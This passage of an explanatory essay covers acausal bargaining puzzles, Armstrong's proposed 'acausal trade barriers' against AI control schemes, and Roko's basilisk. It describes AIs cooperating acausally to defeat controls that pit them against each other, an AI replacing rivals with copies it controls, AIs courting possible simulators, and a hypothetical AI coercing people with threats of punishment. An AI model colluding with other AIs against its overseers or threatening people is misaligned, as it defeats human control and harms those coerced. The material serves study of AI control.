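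One reader worked out the answer for an updateless agent. Let Y be the value to her of each day without Bob, and b the amount by which he reduces it. Suppose she starts out alone in half of the worlds and Bob does in the other half, and never existing counts as 0. If she would refuse to create him, her days are worth Y in half the worlds and nothing in the rest, for an average of Y ÷ 2. If she would create him, they both exist in every world, and her days are worth Y − b. She should therefore create him if he reduces the value of her days by less than half.

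The halves come from the assumption that she and Bob are equally likely to be the one who is missing. More generally, if q is the chance that she is the missing one and n is the value of never existing, she should create Bob when

b < q(Y − n)

If an ordinary day is worth 10 to her, the most that she should put up with from Bob is:

| Chance that she is the missing one | Never existing is worth 0 | Never existing is worth 6 |
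|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,001 | about 0.01 | about 0.004 |

Another reader thought the last row was the realistic one. Bob has to analyse the woman's policy and create her in particular, so a full description of Bob must contain a full description of her. If longer descriptions are less probable, Bob is much less likely to exist than she is. She would then make herself miserable in a thousand worlds to exist in one more. Someone else was relieved by this argument because it means we don't have to fill the universe with hypothetical people who would have created us.

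The reader who had done the calculation replied that she needs at least a rough description of Bob to consider the deal. If the description is complete, it includes a complete description of her, but then a world with her and a machine for making Bob is about as complicated as a world with Bob and a machine for making her. If the description is loose, many people fit it, and at least one of them is more likely to exist than any particular Bob. But a loose description also allows for other characters, such as an Anti-Bob who creates her only if she *doesn't* create Bob. If she thinks Anti-Bob is as likely as Bob and would be no worse to live with, she has no reason to put up with either.

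Prometheus can remove the uncertainty about the odds by drawing up one plan for her and one for Bob, then tossing a fair coin to choose between them. Suppose the coin chose hers. Now q is one half. A reader who suggested this version noticed that Bob is no longer needed. Prometheus could just tell her that on tails he would have created her if and only if he expected her to give him $100 on heads. This is the counterfactual mugging with existence as the prize, and the reader saw no reason to answer it differently from the version with Bob, except perhaps a sense of obligation to him.

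Any such obligation would have to rest on what Bob would have done. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 10 and Bob lowers it to 7. Before the toss, the policy of creating him was worth 7 and refusing was worth 5. Now that she exists, creating him would make each of her days worth 3 less, and she would get nothing from him in return. By Armstrong's argument, she should leave the machine alone, and I think it is hard to say what she would then owe Bob. He has never existed, so he has had no side of a bargain to keep. She might still create him out of kindness if he would enjoy his life, but that reason would be just as good if he would never have created her.

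The same reader imagined a milder Bob, who is only annoying and smells bad, and who thinks the same of her. Each would prefer to live without the other, but would rather live with the other than never exist. The reader compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people both do better if they both cooperate, but each does better still by betraying the other. The cases differ because if cooperation fails here, one of the two never exists, while in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma both prisoners exist and suffer the result.

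### Barriers to acausal trade

An engineer might not want to rely on an AI being persuaded by Armstrong's argument. Several of Armstrong's proposals for controlling AIs depend on setting them against each other, which fails if they cooperate through acausal trade. *Acausal trade barriers* proposes preventing this by changing what the AIs want.

Its example has two AIs that can't communicate. Clippy wants paperclips, and Stapley wants staples. Each can either cooperate, by making ten of the item the other wants, or defect, by making one of the item it wants itself. Both know they are identical apart from their locations and goals, so they expect to make the same choice, and both cooperate. Each gets ten of the item it wants instead of one.

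Armstrong then supposes that Clippy turns on only if some event happens first, such as a button working properly. The event is almost certain, so it makes almost no difference to the original calculation. But Clippy's new utility function subtracts the number of paperclips expected if the button fails. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is on, so if it cooperates, it makes ten paperclips either way.

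| | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if Clippy turns on | 10 | 1 |
| Paperclips if the button fails | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy's new utility | 0 | 1 |

With the same change to Stapley's utility function, both AIs defect, because neither gets credit for items that would have existed without it. One reader objected that Armstrong had just rewritten the payoffs to make cooperation worthless. The reply was that the formula can be applied without knowing what the trade is. It removes whatever an AI gains from partners who can't tell whether it exists, and keeps what the AI achieves directly.

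The same change would make the music lover keep her coins. Under the agreement, there are 8 units of music if Prometheus creates her and 6 if he creates the garden lover, so sharing scores 8 − 6 = 2. If both women would refuse, keeping the coins scores 10 − 0 = 10. Armstrong's insurance argument is meant to convince her that she has no reason to share, whereas the barrier gives her a utility function under which she wouldn't want to.

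Another reader asked whether the barrier just makes an AI behave as if it followed CDT. One reply was that a CDT agent tends to modify itself, and nobody is sure what it would become, whereas an engineer could add the barrier to a more stable theory.

However, the barrier doesn't stop trade with a partner who can check whether Clippy is on and make paperclips only if it is. A reader also worried that an AI might replace other paperclip makers with copies it controls, so that more of the paperclips would count as its own achievement.

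Simulations cause a further problem. If Clippy is in a simulation, so is the button, and the simulators can see whether the button worked and then reward Clippy directly. A Clippy that isn't sure whether it is in a simulation may therefore try to please possible simulators. This amounts to trading with them, which is Armstrong's first exception again.

Armstrong's remedy is to define the AI's goal so that it counts only what happens in universes that follow the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. An AI with this goal would act as if it weren't in a simulation, and would do badly if it were in one. It would also dismiss even a spectacular miracle as a fluke. To soften this, Armstrong suggests multiplying the utility of each world by a number that is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for worlds that look simulated or miraculous. As long as the AI can't affect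 that number, this has the same effect as lowering the probability the AI assigns to being in a simulation.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known story about an agent influencing its own creation involves a threat instead of a bargain. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a benevolent, superintelligent AI would want people to build it as soon as possible. It might therefore punish anyone who had foreseen it and not done all they could to help, because the expectation of punishment would have made people work harder. Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. According to LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk*, the argument works only if people are confident that the AI will exist and know its program well enough to predict that it would really punish them. The AI must also follow a decision theory that can tie its later decision to their earlier prediction, as FDT and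 UDT can but CDT cannot, and the people it threatens must be willing to give in. The AI doesn't need to want anything before it exists, since people would be responding only to a forecast of what it would do.

LessWrong users broadly rejected Roko's argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't make anyone have built it sooner. This objection might not deter an AI that followed FDT, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows enough about any future AI to make the threat work, and that the AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. An agent can also remove the incentive to threaten her by never giving in. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who leaves an FDT agent alone because he can foresee that she wouldn't pay. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* considers the usual reasons for dismissing the argument inconclusive,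 and nobody has yet proved that a theory like UDT is safe from every kind of blackmail. Even without such a proof, Roko's argument still requires a person who can predict an unbuilt AI in detail and would give in to it.
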